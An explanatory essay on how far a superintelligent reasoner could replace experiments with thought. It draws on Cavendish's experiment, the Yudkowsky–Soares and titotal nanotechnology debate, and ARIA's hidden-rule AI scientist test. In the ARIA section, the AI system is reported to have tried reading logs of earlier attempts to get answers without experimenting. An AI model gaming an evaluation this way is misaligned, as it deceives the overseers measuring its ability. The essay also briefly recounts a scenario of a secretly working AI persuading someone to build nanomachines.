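Another assumption is that an effect is some function of its cause plus noise that doesn't depend on the cause. Suppose someone repeatedly rolls a die, tosses a coin, adds 1 to the roll if the coin lands heads, and writes down the roll X and the total Y. A stranger who reads the records will find that, for every value of X, Y is equally often X or X + 1. In the other direction, the spread of X depends on Y. A total of 1 always goes with a roll of 1, and a total of 7 with a roll of 6, but a total of 4 may go with a 3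 or a 4. Under the assumption, only "X causes Y" fits these records. This method fails if the relation is a straight line and both the cause and the noise follow bell curves, because then both directions fit equally well.

A third quantity can also help. Suppose the cabinet also has a blue light. Blue is unrelated to red, but green tends to come on with either. If green controlled red, blue would be related to red through green. So green doesn't control red, assuming no two influences cancel exactly.

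Astronomers have to rely on such assumptions because they can't move a planet. Sometimes a natural change takes the place of an experiment. In 1919 they compared the positions of stars near the eclipsed Sun with the positions of the same stars when the Sun was elsewhere in the sky, which was almost like moving the Sun to see what would happen.

### What Cavendish added

titotal gives Henry Cavendish's experiment of 1798 as an example of what it takes to isolate a variable. Two apples attract each other so weakly that a breeze hides the effect. Cavendish managed to measure the attraction between balls of lead.

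Cavendish hung a rod from a thin wire, with a small ball at each end, and put a large ball beside each small one so that their pulls turned the rod in the same direction. The Earth's gravity pulls downwards, so it doesn't turn a rod that can only swing sideways. A case kept out draughts. When he moved the large balls to the opposite sides of the small ones, their pull reversed and almost everything else stayed the same. The change in the rod's position therefore measured the attraction of the large balls alone.

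The arrangement also made the effect much bigger. titotal gives the mass of a large ball as 160 kilograms. At 23 centimetres from its centre, the acceleration towards it is

6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 160/0.23² ≈ 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ m/s²

which is over 7,000 times the acceleration of titotal's apples. A weak wire magnifies this further. If the rod takes a time T to swing back and forth, a steady acceleration *a* moves its ends by *a* × (T/2π)². For a swing of 15 minutes, that is

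2.0 × 10⁻⁷ × (900/2π)² ≈ 0.004 metres

A webcam that can locate an object to within a millimetre could detect the four-millimetre shift in Cavendish's experiment. His advantage over the superintelligence watching an apple fall came more from the experiment he set up than from the sensor he used to observe it.

Reasoning was part of this experiment, since Newton's law implied that the balls should be heavy and close together. A good reasoner can also learn more from each test by choosing it well. Suppose the lamp at the far end of a cable is dark, so an electrician knows that one of the cable's 1,024 sections is broken. She can learn nothing more by watching the lamp. Testing a random section would give her only 0.011 bits of information on average, but testing whether current reaches the middle of the cable would give her a full bit. By halving the remaining sections with each test, she can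 find the break in ten tests, whereas testing the sections in order would take about 500 on average.

If every section is equally likely to be broken, she can't guarantee finding the break in fewer than ten yes-or-no tests, however clever she is. She could do better only with other evidence, such as a record of where someone was digging last week.

### How many experiments could a better reasoner skip?

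Yudkowsky believes human scientists are more like someone testing the sections in order. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares use a shopping trip to illustrate how experiments would slow down a very fast thinker. The trip takes three hours, including two on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel time to 12 minutes, but the trip still takes 72 minutes because the shopping still takes an hour.

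Yudkowsky and Soares argue, however, that thought can also reduce the time spent on experiments. A good enough reasoner may find that earlier observations already contain the answer, or think of a quicker test. It may run several tests at once and untangle the results afterwards. It may also skip the test by building something that works whichever of its best guesses is right. They say the builders of the first GPS satellites did this by including one clock that used Einstein's theory and another that didn't.

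An imaginary ten-year project might consist of eight years of thinking and two years of waiting for experimental results. A reasoner that thought instantly but needed all the same experiments would finish in two years. If it needed only a tenth of the experiments, and the total wait fell to a tenth as well, it would finish in about ten weeks. The second saving depends on how many of the experiments were avoidable, which surely varies by field.

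Their main example is general relativity. They say the eclipse test came eight years after the theory, which is right only if one counts from 1911, when Einstein first calculated how far the Sun should bend starlight. The test came less than four years after he finished the theory. They think the delay didn't slow science down, because the theory already explained the drift in Mercury's orbit. They argue that scientists prefer new observations to old ones partly to guard against hindsight and cheating, and that a better reasoner wouldn't need to do this.

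The history supports them in part. Einstein's earlier version of the theory predicted too small a drift for Mercury, so existing data counted against it. But his 1911 figure for the bending of starlight was only half the correct one, and good photographs of an eclipse at that time would have exposed the mistake. Astronomers also knew Mercury's drift only because they had spent many years measuring the planet's position.

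titotal accepts that an AI could work out the laws of physics much faster than people did from the same information. He denies that it could do so without the experiments. Since Yudkowsky and Soares agree that some experiments are necessary, the two sides differ mainly about how many.

### Could a nanomachine work the first time?

The disagreement is sharpest over nanotechnology, which here means molecular-scale machines that could build copies of themselves. *Contra EY* quotes a scenario from Yudkowsky in which an AI orders proteins over the internet and persuades someone to mix them. The proteins form a tiny factory that builds more advanced machines.

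*Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* argues that reasoning can't replace experiments, because an AI might need much less data than people do but would still need some. An engineer can design a circuit board that works the first time because other people have already tested every chip on it. Nobody has a stock of well-tested parts for nanomachines. The known laws of physics probably determine how such a machine would behave, but calculating this exactly would take far too much computing power. Physicists therefore use approximations, and they need experiments to find out when these fail.

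Yudkowsky answers that people used to say the same about proteins. In the passage that *Contra EY* quotes, he recalls critics asking how even a superintelligence could predict protein folding without planet-sized computers. He adds that people say this less often since AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. AlphaFold is a good example of reasoning replacing laboratory work, and it didn't have to simulate every atom. But it learned from a large database of shapes that biologists had found by experiment, and no comparable database exists for kinds of machines that nobody has built.

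A reader of the essay objected that AlphaFold still makes errors, which would multiply in a design that had to work the first time. Suppose a design depends on 100 independent predictions, each with a 99% chance of being right. The chance that all of them are right is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

Another reader replied that a superintelligence could choose the most predictable parts, leave safety margins as bridge builders do, and try many designs at once. With ten independent designs, the chance that at least one works rises to about 99%. But designs that rely on the same faulty approximation aren't independent and may all fail together.

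titotal's *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* describes what happened when a real project relied mostly on calculation. In the early 2000s, a group of researchers began planning a factory that would build objects out of diamond, atom by atom. Their first step was a tool for placing two carbon atoms on a diamond surface. In one simulation, the best version of the tool failed to leave the atoms behind four times out of five. A later and more detailed simulation had it succeeding every time, which titotal found hard to believe. The project's only experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, could have settled the question by trying it. But after ten months they had only a few blurry images of a diamond surface, and without better ones they couldn't have seen whether the atoms were in place. They switched to silicon, which was much easier to work with.

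titotal calls this the kind of practical problem that a theorist easily misses. Moriarty had warned in 2004, however, that even the simplest step would be nearly impossible in practice, and he knew this from years of moving molecules around on surfaces. A reasoner with access to that experience might have expected some of the trouble without repeating it.

In the comments on titotal's essay, a reader asked whether a million superintelligences could solve the problem within a few years, and put the chance at about 50%. titotal thought that experiments would slow them down. If they relied on human laboratories, they would have to work at a human pace, and building an automated laboratory would itself need people and probably take years. The reader replied that building one might take less than a year with a whole nation helping, but titotal had been considering an AI that worked in secret.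 Both described their estimates as guesses.

Yudkowsky and Soares also offer a guess in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, another page of their supplement. Designing such machines seems to them "mostly like a cognitive challenge", and they don't expect the testing to take very long. They add that the book's argument doesn't depend on this guess. They spend most of the page arguing that the machines are physically possible, since living cells already contain molecular machines that can build a huge variety of structures from instructions.

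One of their own examples shows that working out what is possible can be much easier than working out how to build it. In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman calculated that every book ever written would fit into a speck 1/200 of an inch wide if each bit took 100 atoms. DNA already stored information more densely, so he could be confident that the physics allowed it. More than sixty years later, the best memory cards use a larger piece of material and hold 1/57 as much. Feynman needed only arithmetic and some biology, but engineers have needed decades of trial and error. A superintelligence might have needed far less time, but the example doesn't show how much less.

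### Starting from nothing or from a library

People in this debate often confuse two claims. One is that a system with no prior knowledge could infer how the world works from very little data, such as three frames of a falling apple. The other is that a system with access to humanity's recorded knowledge would need little new data to learn much more.

Arguments about actual AI rely almost entirely on the second claim. A language model trained on the internet has Cavendish's result in its training data and doesn't need to repeat his experiment. The AI in the nanotechnology scenario would likewise start with the published results of chemistry and biology. titotal argues against the first claim in his essay on the apple, and he says himself that no real AI would have so little data. Someone can therefore accept everything he says about the apple and still fear that an AI with access to published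 research could invent dangerous technology quickly.

Whether the second claim is true also depends on the question. An engineer who wants to know the strength of a common steel can look it up in a table because someone else has already done the experiment. For a new alloy, she pulls a sample in a machine until it breaks. A better reasoner could perhaps predict the strength from results for similar alloys, but the predictions would be less reliable the less similar the alloys were. Published results are also sometimes wrong, and a reasoner who can't repeat an experiment may be unable to tell which results to trust.

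### A test with invented laws

ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) reports a test of whether AI systems can discover rules that no library contains. ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, built five virtual worlds, one each for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect. Each had about five hidden rules unlike those on Earth. An AI system called Albert could investigate each world for up to 24 hours with three to six simulated instruments. One copy of a language model proposed hypotheses and experiments, another chose which to pursue, and a third carried out the experiment. The copies repeated these steps until the system submitted a theory.

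Albert found all five chemistry rules with GPT-5.5 as its language model, but only two with Gemini 3.5 Flash. In the cause-and-effect world, Gemini found every relationship and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five rules in ecology, physics or genetics, and there were some rules that no model found. Scores had risen considerably over the previous six months.

These results are evidence against the view that language models can only repeat variations on rules they have already read. But Albert could keep running experiments, so the results don't show that the models could have managed with little data. The scoring was also generous. ARIA used the best of three attempts in each world and didn't deduct marks for false rules, so a theory with several wrong guesses could still get full marks. ARIA has kept the rules secret so that they don't end up in training data, which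 is sensible but makes it hard for outsiders to judge how unfamiliar the rules were. In some early runs, the system tried to read the logs of previous attempts, which would have let it find the answers without experimenting, so ARIA blocked access to the logs.

Using simulated instruments also avoided much of what slows down real research. titotal points out that people in a laboratory have to order parts, prepare samples and work out why the last experiment went wrong. An AI that does well in ARIA's worlds might still spend most of its time waiting in a real laboratory.

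A second test came closer to measuring how many experiments a system needs. Albert had to mix 40 imaginary compounds to make the best possible material, and each experiment reduced its score. ARIA found surprisingly little benefit from simply letting Albert write its own programs or remember successful strategies from earlier runs. In some runs a program helped, but in others Albert spent a long time debugging it. ARIA could use a similar penalty in the worlds with hidden rules. It could also give a second system the same number of observations, chosen at random, to measure how much Albert gains from choosing its own experiments.
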